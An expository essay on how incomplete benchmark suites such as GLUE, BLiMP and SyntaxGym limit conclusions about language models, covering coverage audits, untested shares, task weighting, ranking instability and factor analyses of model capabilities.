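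Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of convenience sampling with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The contest does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the questions would poorly predict how a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. GLUE took its nine tasks from existing datasets, and each task likewise inherited the peculiarities of its source.

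The reviewers classified 61.2% of the benchmarks as measuring a composite ability, one with several components. Acting as an agent, for example, requires recognising what a user wants, among other things. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, but this is only possible if the authors have named them. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested. People who disagree about the definition of an ability can also disagree about whether a component is missing.

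Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to measure. The standard was low, since a paper could meet it by using realistic programming tasks or by arguing that its design captured users' intentions better. About 207 benchmarks had no such evidence. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others meant to measure a similar ability, the kind of comparison that Cronbach and Meehl expected of a psychological test.

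These percentages are approximate because judging a benchmark's design is partly subjective. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and the average agreement between reviewers was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, so practice outside academic research may be better or worse.

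### Concepts counted inside a model

Authors could check their sample more easily with a long list of the things a text can involve. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take such a list from inside a language model, using a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long row of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the row as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many entries respond to one recognisable thing, such as Premier League football. Researchers then use a language model to give each entry a short label, based on texts that activate it. Bohacek and colleagues call the entries *concepts*.

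Their main analysis uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. They ran it on ten benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, and recorded how strongly each concept responded to each test item, averaged over the item's length. They defined the coverage of concept *c* in benchmark *b* as

coverage(*b*, *c*) = total activation of *c* in *b* / average total activation of all concepts in *b*

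If a dictionary has four concepts whose total activations in a benchmark are 8, 3, 1 and 0, dividing each total by their average, 3, gives coverage values of 2.67, 1, 0.33 and 0. Coverage values in a benchmark always average 1, so a few heavily used concepts push most of the others below 1. A concept's coverage in the whole collection is the average of its coverage in the ten benchmarks.

Bohacek and colleagues found that a few concepts, including football news and the start of a new conversation, had very high coverage, while most had little. Concepts about the AI system's own situation, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a role, were near the bottom. The researchers classified 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, as missing from all ten benchmarks. These included the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and the classification of products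 or activities under regulations.

Individual benchmarks missed far more, and all but one lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Most of these gaps are harmless, since a set of arithmetic problems does not need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, and it selected between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. Some relevant concepts were also missing, and AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, had no items that activated the concept "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

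The ten benchmarks do not necessarily test the other 99% of the dictionary, because a concept becomes active when a text involves it, whether or not the question depends on it. If a passage about Manchester United comes with a question about a date, football counts as covered, even though a model can answer without knowing anything about football. Bohacek and colleagues say that activation is not evidence of ability. The method is better at finding what is absent from a benchmark than at showing what it tests.

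The figure of 314 also depends on the dictionary. Repeating the analysis with a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 concepts, from Google's model Gemma 2 2B, gave a similarly shaped distribution, but the concepts in the two dictionaries matched only by theme. For example, Llama's concept for explaining how long something takes roughly matched a broader Gemma concept for dates and number sequences. The overall skew is therefore better established than the number of missing concepts. Most of the quoted labels name topics or conversational situations, so the method offers little help in finding a missing phenomenon such as agreement or double negation. GLUE and SyntaxGym were not among the ten benchmarks.

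### Thin coverage under a broad label

A suite can list a phenomenon but test only a small part of it. BLiMP has a category called ellipsis, but Graichen and colleagues note that it covers only particular cases of noun phrase ellipsis. In one of its two paradigms, a model should prefer "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few" to "Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important". The category does not test sentences that leave out a verb phrase ("Anne cleaned the book, and Stacey did too") or most of an embedded question ("Someone called, but I don't know who"). Several models match or beat people on the category, but Graichen and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in these pairs are easy to notice, which would make the score a poor measure of how well models handle ellipsis in general.

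Many BLiMP pairs also contain clues that have little to do with grammar. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each of the 67 paradigms. The rules use only surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a certain word, which letter a word ends in or which of the two sentences is longer. Three of the rules appear below.

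| Phenomenon | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | Rule | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | Choose the sentence without "ever" | 100% |
| Question words | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | Choose the sentence containing "wh" | 100% |
| Ellipsis | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few. | …one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | Choose the sentence that ends in a number or a word like "few" | 85% |

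The rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP, not far below the 88.6% for individual people, and scored 100% on 14 paradigms. In the other ellipsis paradigm, choosing the sentence whose last word appears earlier in the sentence was right more than 99% of the time. The rules did worst on some of the agreement and binding paradigms. They got only 50% to 56% right where another noun stood between the subject and the verb.

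This doesn't show that language models use such rules. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing which sentences were correct, whereas a language model isn't trained on BLiMP. Some of the rules also contradict each other, because BLiMP has separate paradigms for missing and filled objects. A model with a fixed preference for question words would score close to 100% on pairs like the one about Brett, where the object is missing, and close to 0% on pairs where it is present.

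Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained a model that predicts each word from the four before it, using about 5 million words of speech to children. It scored 50.7% on BLiMP, which is chance level, while a small transformer trained on the same text scored 60.7%. So a simple learner doesn't automatically find the surface clues in the test. The result with hand-written rules mainly weakens the evidence from any single paradigm, because a perfect score on it can be achieved with almost no knowledge of the phenomenon in its label.

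BLiMP, SyntaxGym and Marvin and Linzen's set all cover subject-verb agreement, but only Marvin and Linzen's can catch a model that matches every verb to the first noun in the sentence. In four of BLiMP's six subject-verb paradigms, the verb comes directly after its subject, so a model only has to learn which pairs of neighbouring words go together. In the other two, a distracting noun comes in between, but the subject is always the first noun. A model that uses the first-noun rule could therefore pass all six, and the rule also works on SyntaxGym's item about the farmer near the clerks. It fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles", a type of sentence that Marvin and Linzen included.

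Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset as a more varied alternative. Linguists built it from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and in *Core Syntax*, a textbook by David Adger. It covers 255 phenomena with 519 types of sentence, and each type has eight hand-written versions with different words. One contrast is between "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". The eight versions show whether a model judges a structure consistently. People's ratings of them varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while those of the neural models varied by 0.451 to 0.554. A test with only one or two wordings per structure could easily misrepresent a model. However, the dataset is much smaller than BLiMP, and its sentences carry no labels for phenomena, so it can't show which areas of grammar a model handles poorly.

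### Every audit needs a list of its own

An auditor measures a suite's coverage as a share of a reference list of language phenomena. The lists in these audits are all incomplete, and each leaves a different kind of gap undetected.

| Audit | What it counts against | Gaps it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 47 entries from an introductory textbook | Phenomena that the textbook's summaries leave out |
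| Graichen and colleagues | Labels based on the terms that researchers used | Phenomena that nobody has studied |
| Bean and colleagues | The benchmark authors' own accounts of what they measure | Parts of an ability that the authors never thought of |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Concepts that a language model has learned | Concepts that the model lacks |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Languages and tasks found in 51 benchmarks | Languages that none of the 51 includes |

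The last row leaves out the most. The 219 languages in the multilingual audit are about 3% of the roughly 7,000 in the world, so a language that appears in even one dataset is already better served than most. The autoencoder method has a more awkward limitation because, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot detect concepts that the model has never learned. The model will probably fail questions that depend on those concepts, so the method can miss the gaps that would change the model's score most. A dictionary from a more capable model would reduce the problem but not remove it.

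The difficulty can be stated exactly. Let *U* be all the phenomena of a language, *R* the reference list and *S* the phenomena that a suite tests. An audit reports

|*S* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

which is the share of the reference list that the suite tests. What readers want to know is |*S*| / |*U*|, the share of the whole language. The two will be close if *R* is a fair sample of *U*, and otherwise they can differ by any amount. Suppose that English syntax has 470 phenomena of the same size as the textbook's, and that SyntaxGym tests none outside the textbook. Its true coverage would be 16/470, or 3.4%, instead of 34%.

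The error can also go the other way, because the 34% leaves out some of the English that SyntaxGym covers. The suite started with six tests of garden-path sentences and four of negative polarity items, and neither phenomenon has an entry of its own among the textbook's 47. This is direct evidence that the textbook's list is incomplete.

Part of the LI-Adger dataset comes closer to a proper reference list. The linguists who compiled it drew examples at random from the 2001 to 2010 issues of *Linguistic Inquiry*, so a score on them can estimate performance on all examples of that kind in those issues. But the journal publishes what interests theoretical linguists, who have little reason to write about a construction that everybody already understands. They also write little there about how people ask for clarification in conversation.

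Comparing two lists of phenomena gives a rough idea of how many both miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team lists 60 phenomena and another lists 50, with 30 in common, the first list contains 60% of the second. If the teams worked independently, the first list should also contain about 60% of all phenomena, which gives a total of 100. The two lists together name 80, so both would miss about 20. Real teams don't work independently, because linguists read the same textbooks and test the phenomena that earlier papers made famous. Their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too small. The method also requires the teams to agree on what counts as one phenomenon.

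Some conclusions hold even if the reference list is incomplete. The 31 textbook entries that Hu and colleagues left unticked are gaps in their tests, however many phenomena the textbook omits. Auditors can also use one list to compare two suites if they tick entries by the same standard for both. A high percentage of covered entries is harder to interpret, because a suite could reach 100% on a short list and still leave out most of the language.

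## What an average score means when aspects are missing

If a model averages 90% on a suite that covers about a third of English syntax, its level on all of English syntax also depends on the two thirds the suite leaves out. Even without scores for those two thirds, we can calculate some limits on the model's overall level from the 90%.

### The untested share

Let *c* be the share of the full construct that a suite tests, S a model's average on that share, and M its average on everything else, which nobody has measured. The model's true level is

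T = *c*S + (1 − *c*)M

SyntaxGym's initial tests touched 34% of textbook phenomena, so *c* = 0.34 if every phenomenon has the same weight. If S = 0.90, the tested part adds 0.34 × 0.90 = 0.306 to T. The untested part adds nothing if the model fails all of it (M = 0) and 0.66 if the model gets all of it right (M = 1). So T can lie anywhere from 0.306 to 0.966.

This range is always 1 − *c* wide. A perfect score on the suite would move it to between 0.34 and 1 without narrowing it. Writing more items for the same phenomena would not narrow the range either, since that only makes S more precise.

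Few people would expect a model with 90% on the tested part to score 0 on the rest. If the test uses sentence pairs and the model scores at least 50% on the rest, as it would by guessing, the lower limit rises to 0.306 + 0.33 = 0.636. But a model can score below 50% if it regularly gives the wrong sentence the higher probability. Quoting 90% as the model's overall level assumes that M equals S. The 90% would be a fair estimate if the testers had drawn their phenomena at random from a full list, or if scores on different phenomena were reliably correlated.

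Missing aspects can also reverse a comparison between two models:

True lead = *c* × (lead on the tested part) + (1 − *c*) × (lead on the rest)

If coverage is 0.34 and model A leads model B by 5 points on the tested part, that part adds 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 points to A's overall lead. B is better overall if it leads by more than 1.7 / 0.66, or about 2.6 points, on the rest. The lead B needs rises quickly as coverage increases.

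| Share of the construct tested | Lead on the rest that cancels a 5-point lead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points |
| 34% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 45 points |
| 95% | 95 points |

A 5-point lead on the suite is certain to hold for the whole construct only if the suite covers more than about 95% of it, because the other model could lead by up to 100 points on the missing aspects.

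Part of a small lead may also be luck, because the top model on a leaderboard has usually been fortunate in the particular items tested. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the correction for this on 14 benchmarks, and it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top model. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

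### Weights matter even when nothing is missing

Suppose, for argument's sake, that GLUE's nine tasks were all there is to language understanding. The crowdworkers' 3.2-point lead over BigBird comes entirely from WNLI, the pronoun puzzles, where they are 30.8 points ahead. Over the other eight tasks BigBird leads by about 0.26 points. Now give WNLI a weight *w* and divide the remaining weight equally among the other eight. The two sides tie when

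30.8*w* = 0.26(1 − *w*)

which gives a *w* of about 0.8%. The crowdworkers win if WNLI counts for more than that, and BigBird wins if it counts for less.

If every test item counted equally, WNLI would have almost no weight, and the Quora questions, on which BigBird beat people by about 11 points, would determine the average. That weighting would suit a company that wants to merge duplicate questions on its website, but not a linguist who studies pronouns. The model's answers are the same under any weighting, so more testing could not settle which weights are right.

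### High averages and failed phenomena

An average can also hide large differences between the aspects that a suite does test. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (April 2026), Renduchintala and Bhatia compared models' overall scores on BLiMP with their scores on individual paradigms. The smallest model in the table is GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and which they trained on web text. The largest, Llama-3 70B from 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each pair of examples, the first sentence is the acceptable one.

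| Pairs of this type | GPT-2 Small, 100 million tokens | GPT-2 Small, 10 billion tokens | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the boys that Mary has met have ever sung" / "The boys that only Mary has met have ever sung" | 20.9 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| "It's herself that Mary admires" / "It's herself that admires Mary" | 37.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 | 49.6 |
| "Every boy was there singing" / "There was every boy singing" | 23.4 | 23.2 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
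| "Who did Mary's visiting Ann annoy?" / "Who did Mary's visiting annoy Ann?" | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 49.9 |
| **All 67 paradigms** | **74.8** | **80.1** | **81.5** | **84.2** |

Llama-3 70B averages 84.2 overall but does no better than guessing, which would score 50, on two of these four paradigms. Newer models may do better, but in this comparison more training text and more parameters did not reliably fix the failures. On the "herself" pairs, GPT-2 Small improved early in its longer training run and then got worse.

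The small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens scored above 90% on 19 of the 67 paradigms and below 50% on nine. It was right every time on pairs like "Mary thinks that she left" and "Mary thinks that herself left". These and the "It's herself" pairs belong to BLiMP's binding category, whose 74% average describes neither set well. Not every low score shows missing knowledge. "Every boy was there singing" is hardly natural English, so the low scores on that row may be partly due to the test.

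Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that some constructions are too rare in web text. To test this, they replaced 1% of GPT-2 Small's 100 million training tokens with documents written by another language model. Each document was an ordinary piece of writing, such as a news story or a legal text, that included a sentence with one chosen construction, giving the model roughly 3,000 examples of it. They repeated the experiment for each of the nine paradigms that scored below 50%, and trained a control model on synthetic text without any chosen construction.

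Scores rose on eight of the nine paradigms. The "only" pairs went from 20.9 to 69.4, and the "It's herself" pairs from 37.2 to 78.9. As few as 30 example sentences raised the "herself" pairs to 72.3. The exception was a paradigm in which another noun stands between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to. Two of the eight that improved stayed below 50.

These results are good evidence that a small model can learn most of the constructions, but weaker evidence of how much the added examples contributed, because scores on a construction also changed a lot in runs that targeted others. The "Mary's visiting" pairs reached 52.2 in their own run, but scored from 31.3 to 49.5 in the other runs. The "only" result is more convincing, because no other run scored above 45.4 on those pairs. The synthetic sentences also followed the same templates as BLiMP's acceptable sentences, so part of each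 gain may come from familiarity with a sentence pattern rather than a grasp of the rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia tried the method on only one small model.

A large change on one paradigm barely affects a model's overall BLiMP score. A rise of 48.5 points on one of the 67 paradigms adds 0.7 points to the average, and a fall from a perfect score to guessing lowers it by about the same amount.

The 67 scores also make it possible to try out the omission formula in a case where M is known. Imagine a suite that contains only BLiMP's 16 agreement paradigms, the kind of phenomenon that researchers test most. The small GPT-2 averages 87.4 on these and 70.8 on the other 51. With *c* = 16/67, or 0.24, the formula gives

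T = 0.24 × 87.4 + 0.76 × 70.8 ≈ 74.8

so the agreement suite would overstate the model's BLiMP level by more than 12 points. Weights matter here too. Averaging within each of BLiMP's 12 categories first, and then across the categories, turns the same answers into a score of 77.5. The difference of 2.7 points is as large as the gap between SmolLM2 1.7B and Llama-3 70B in the table.

### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

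Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, recalculated the average scores of about 55 models on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks to see how using fewer tasks would change the rankings. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another about the top three or top five. Many of the models were variants of one basic design and probably had similar scores, so small differences may explain much of the reshuffling, but leaderboards often compare similar models too.

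They found the same problem in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. When they removed a single task, which asks a model to work out nested operations on lists of numbers, a model that had not been in the top three moved to first place. In a suite of 19 image tasks, a different model came first on natural photographs, on specialist images such as medical scans, and on tests of spatial structure.

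Adding tasks makes the winner more stable, but perhaps less than one would hope. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested algorithms that learn to control simulated systems from recorded data. It reports that the winner on subsets of 10 to 15 tasks, about the size of earlier suites, differed from the winner on the full collection roughly 20% to 25% of the time. A moderate random search also found subsets of that size that favoured different algorithms. A researcher could therefore choose, deliberately or not, a reasonable-looking set of tasks that favours a new method.

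Rankings of language models have a similar weakness. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found substantial variation between subjects within MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how far an overall ranking could move while the order of models on each task stayed the same. They replace some of a task's answer key with random labels, which lowers every model's score on the task and shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their expected order. Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two yes/no tasks, and model B scores 80 and 69. A leads on average by 75 to 74.5. If half of the first task's labels become random, A's expected score there is (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 and B's is 65. A is still better on that task,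 but B now leads overall by 67 to 65. Adding random labels has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight.

They then searched for the amounts of noise that would change each leaderboard most. They also measured how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones.

| Suite | Models | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models that swap places | Largest move by one model |
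|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | About 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | About 9 places |
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | About 85 places |

OpenLLM combines six tasks, including mathematics, science questions and common sense. The tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE are more alike, so their rankings are steadier, but one model could still move about 62 places on GLUE. These shifts are close to worst cases, since the search could reduce a task to about 1% of its real labels, which nearly removes it. When at least half of the labels had to stay intact, 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM could still swap places.

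Across ten collections of tasks, three of them built for comparison, disagreement between tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs whose order could swap when the weights changed. Adding tests for the missing aspects improves a suite's coverage, but if the new tests rank the models differently from the old ones, the overall ranking depends more on the weights. A suite made of one task copied many times would have perfectly stable rankings but would cover only what that task tests.

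### Averaging and its alternatives

Some researchers blame the plain average and propose combining the systems' rankings on each task instead, as an election combines votes. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, applied several voting rules to the GLUE leaderboard. The same system came first under each rule they compared, but the order below it changed considerably. People ranked 15th by average score but second under a rule that counts how many tasks each contestant wins, because they were still the best at several tasks, including MNLI and RTE. *What are the best systems?* (2022) also reports, based on more than 270,000 scores, including GLUE's, that combining rankings leads to different conclusions about the best systems than averaging does.

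Rofin and colleagues also searched for task weights that would make each system a winner. A system wins if no other system beats it on tasks with more total weight than the tasks on which it beats that other system. They found such weights for 10 of the 22 entries on SuperGLUE. One of these, T5, wins if two of the reading tasks each carry half the weight and the others none. No weights work for the other 12 entries, so readers can rule them out as winners on these tasks without agreeing on weights.

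With voting rules, unlike averages, adding a model can change the order of two others. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models finish in the order A, B, C on four tasks; B, C, A on three; and C, A, B on two. A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie. Adding a fourth model that loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six puts B ahead of A, although A and B keep the same order on every task.

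Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this kind if it has to accept any possible set of rankings. No such rule can meet all of three reasonable conditions:

- If every task ranks A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show that the problem is common when a ranking combines accuracy with speed and length of output. Adding one model changed the order of existing models in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from one point, a majority vote between each pair of models gives a consistent order. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of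 models and measures that they tried, so a tester can check for it but can't assume it.

A plain average avoids the newcomer problem, but it gives more influence to tasks on which models' scores differ more. If models differ by 30 points on one task and 2 on another, the first mostly decides the ranking, even if the second matters more to language understanding. Changing the rule doesn't remove the need to judge how much each task matters.

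### Conclusions and what they need

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark result as a premise that supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. Stronger conclusions usually need more assumptions. An incomplete suite can be enough to support some claims about language and useless for others.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has not mastered English syntax | One genuine and repeatable failure |
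| Model A is better than model B | An order that survives other reasonable tasks and weights |
| Models have improved on these tasks | The same list, items and weights at both times |
| The model understands English in general | Tests that cover the construct or sample it fairly |

Mastery means handling every phenomenon, so one failure is enough to refute it, even if the suite omits other phenomena. The tester still has to rule out a faulty test, such as an "acceptable" sentence that most people would reject. A single failure also reveals little about the model's overall level. If one paradigm has a weight of 1/67 and a model scores 50% on it, its true average could still be as high as 99.3%.

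GLUE's tasks and weights stayed the same after its launch, so the rise in its best average was real improvement on those nine tasks. Scores on different task lists can't be compared this way, so the lower initial scores on SuperGLUE did not mean that models had become worse. Even with a fixed list, a gain on the tested aspects may come with a loss on untested ones. When Renduchintala and Bhatia added examples of questions like "David would cure what snake?", their model improved on those questions by 17.9 points but fell from 91.4 to 74.1 on pairs like "the forgotten article" and "the forgot article". Some of that fall may be chance variation between training runs, but a suite without those pairs would have shown only the gain.

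Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that they only need to rank models usefully. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article with the same title as his 2025 book, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The evidence comes mostly from ImageNet, a set of photographs that systems must sort into 1,000 classes. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size, from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

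Scores carry over to new data less well than rankings do. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet could therefore help researchers choose between two designs, even though its error rates poorly predicted how often either would fail on other pictures. It also had obvious gaps and odd weights, since 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

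The defence works for language suites when different tests rank models in much the same order and the gaps between models are too large to be luck. GLUE partly meets this standard, because its tasks mostly agree. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives some support from newer benchmarks. Scores predicted from other results put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the models were at least five points apart. But Hardt concedes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to today's multi-task language benchmarks. Developers now train models on huge amounts of web text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test.

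Small details of a test can also affect how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings with those from HELM, another evaluation project, on the same 14 benchmarks. On ten of them, the average correlation was 0.74. On the other four, where a model had to write an answer that matched a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because the two projects worded their prompts differently. The exact figures mean little, because the comparison involved only three models, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

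A ranking may also be useful to researchers but mislead people who use the models. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system that beat the leading physics-based model on several measures in a standard benchmark. The usual measures penalise too lightly errors on rare, severe events such as storms. An energy company that plans around storms would need a different weighting or its own test. Similarly, the model with the best SyntaxGym average is a sensible starting point for research on grammar, but a publisher who needs correct pronouns should look at the pronoun scores.

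**General understanding.** This claim is the hardest to support. To guarantee that T is at least 0.90 whatever happens on the untested part, *c*S must be at least 0.90, so a suite with 85% coverage could not guarantee it even with a perfect score. A fair sample could support the claim with much less coverage, but SuperGLUE, as Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out, has no well-specified task to sample from. Without one, nobody can put a number on *c*, so the formula sets no limits on T.

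Bean and colleagues also want authors to say which aspects a benchmark excludes. Neither this nor a separate score for each tested part supplies the missing scores, but separate scores let readers apply the weights that suit their purpose and see which failures an average of 84 includes.

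## Whether performance on tested aspects predicts the rest

A high average on an incomplete suite leaves a model's overall level very uncertain if we know nothing about the untested aspects. Defenders of GLUE or SyntaxGym can reply that performance on the tested aspects is evidence about the rest. If models that do well on agreement also do well on negation, ellipsis and everything else, a modest set of tests is enough. Psychologists reason this way about intelligence tests, which also sample a small part of what people can do.

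### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers usually examine this idea with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation near 1 means that a model's position on one test almost fixes its position on the other, and a correlation near 0 means that one is no guide to the other. Suppose that a hundred models take three tests, with these invented results:

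| | Agreement | Negation | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Pronouns | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The next step is to ask whether one hidden quantity, a *factor*, could produce all three correlations. In the simplest version, a model's score on a test is

*x* = λ*f* + *e*

Here *x* is the score, rescaled so that each test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's value on the factor is *f*. The test's *loading*, λ, is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *e* is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If the *e* terms of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loading of the agreement test therefore satisfies

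λ² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

so λ is 0.9, and the loadings of the other two tests come out at 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for a share λ² of the variation in each test, which is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. With more tests, one factor seldom reproduces every correlation, so researchers add others until the remaining mismatch is small.

If ellipsis also had a loading of 0.8 on this factor, the three scores would predict a model's relative performance on ellipsis fairly well. But researchers can learn that loading only by testing some models on ellipsis. Correlations also don't reflect the level of the scores. If every model scored 40 points lower on ellipsis than on agreement, the correlation would be 1. Agreement scores would then rank the models correctly on ellipsis but overstate each model's ellipsis score by 40 points.

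### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* traces this observation to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904 and notes that researchers have proposed several causes, including a single general ability and many small abilities that different tests share.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the same pattern in language models. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and everyday reasoning. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Following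 a theory of human intelligence, they expected four separate abilities beneath the general one, but the statistical model with four abilities produced impossible results (negative variances). They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge.

A similar result holds for GLUE itself. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that Ilić found a single factor explaining 85% of performance on the GLUE leaderboard and on one for newer models. GLUE could therefore probably lose a task or two without much effect on its rankings. The result is weaker evidence about the aspects GLUE omits, because most of GLUE's tasks share a sentence-pair format, so their scores are likely to correlate anyway.

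Within grammar, the best evidence comes from a review by Graichen and colleagues. The papers they reviewed report about 31 scores for each category of BLiMP, and the scores within a category differ widely. Most of that spread reflects each model's overall performance on BLiMP, since the models rank in much the same order across categories. Larger models and models with more training text generally score higher. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues compared results across SyntaxGym's six groups of tests, the two GPT-2 models trained on web text beat all the others in every group.

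A test of agreement probably helps to rank models on binding or quantifiers. BLiMP's categories share a format, though, which may make them rank models more similarly than tests of other kinds would. Models' typical scores still differ a good deal between categories, so a model's agreement score is a poor estimate of its binding score.

Ruan and colleagues used the correlations to make predictions. They collected the scores of 77 base models, meaning models trained only to predict text, on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Then they applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores with the most variation. The first component, roughly an average of everything, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. To predict a model's error rate *E* on some other task, they used

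log(*E* / (1 − *E*)) ≈ β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's values on the three components. They estimated the β weights and α from 47 weaker models and checked the predictions on 30 stronger ones.

The predictions were good even for tasks that seem to go suddenly from impossible to easy as models grow, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The weaker models often scored barely above chance on these tasks. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for future models, which were accurate for 20 models released later.

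In all these cases, however, they already had the weaker models' scores on the task they were predicting. Their method can save a developer from running every known test on every new model, but it cannot predict performance on an aspect of language that nobody has tested.

Strong correlations also make it harder to say what a suite measures. Kearns points out that a mathematics benchmark should correlate more with other mathematics benchmarks than with geography quizzes. Otherwise, the scores are no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Similarly, if SyntaxGym's average predicted everything equally well, its gaps would matter less, but there would be reason to doubt that it measures syntax in particular.

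### Grammar and reasoning as separate abilities

Other studies find more than one important factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from the evaluation project HELM. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation.

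BLiMP, one of the 27 tasks, had a loading of 0.80 on the language modelling factor and close to zero on the other two factors. Tests of next-word prediction also loaded on the language modelling factor. BLiMP's correlation was only 0.15 with GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and 0.19 with the academic questions of MMLU. In this group of models, scores on exam questions hardly predicted performance on grammar.

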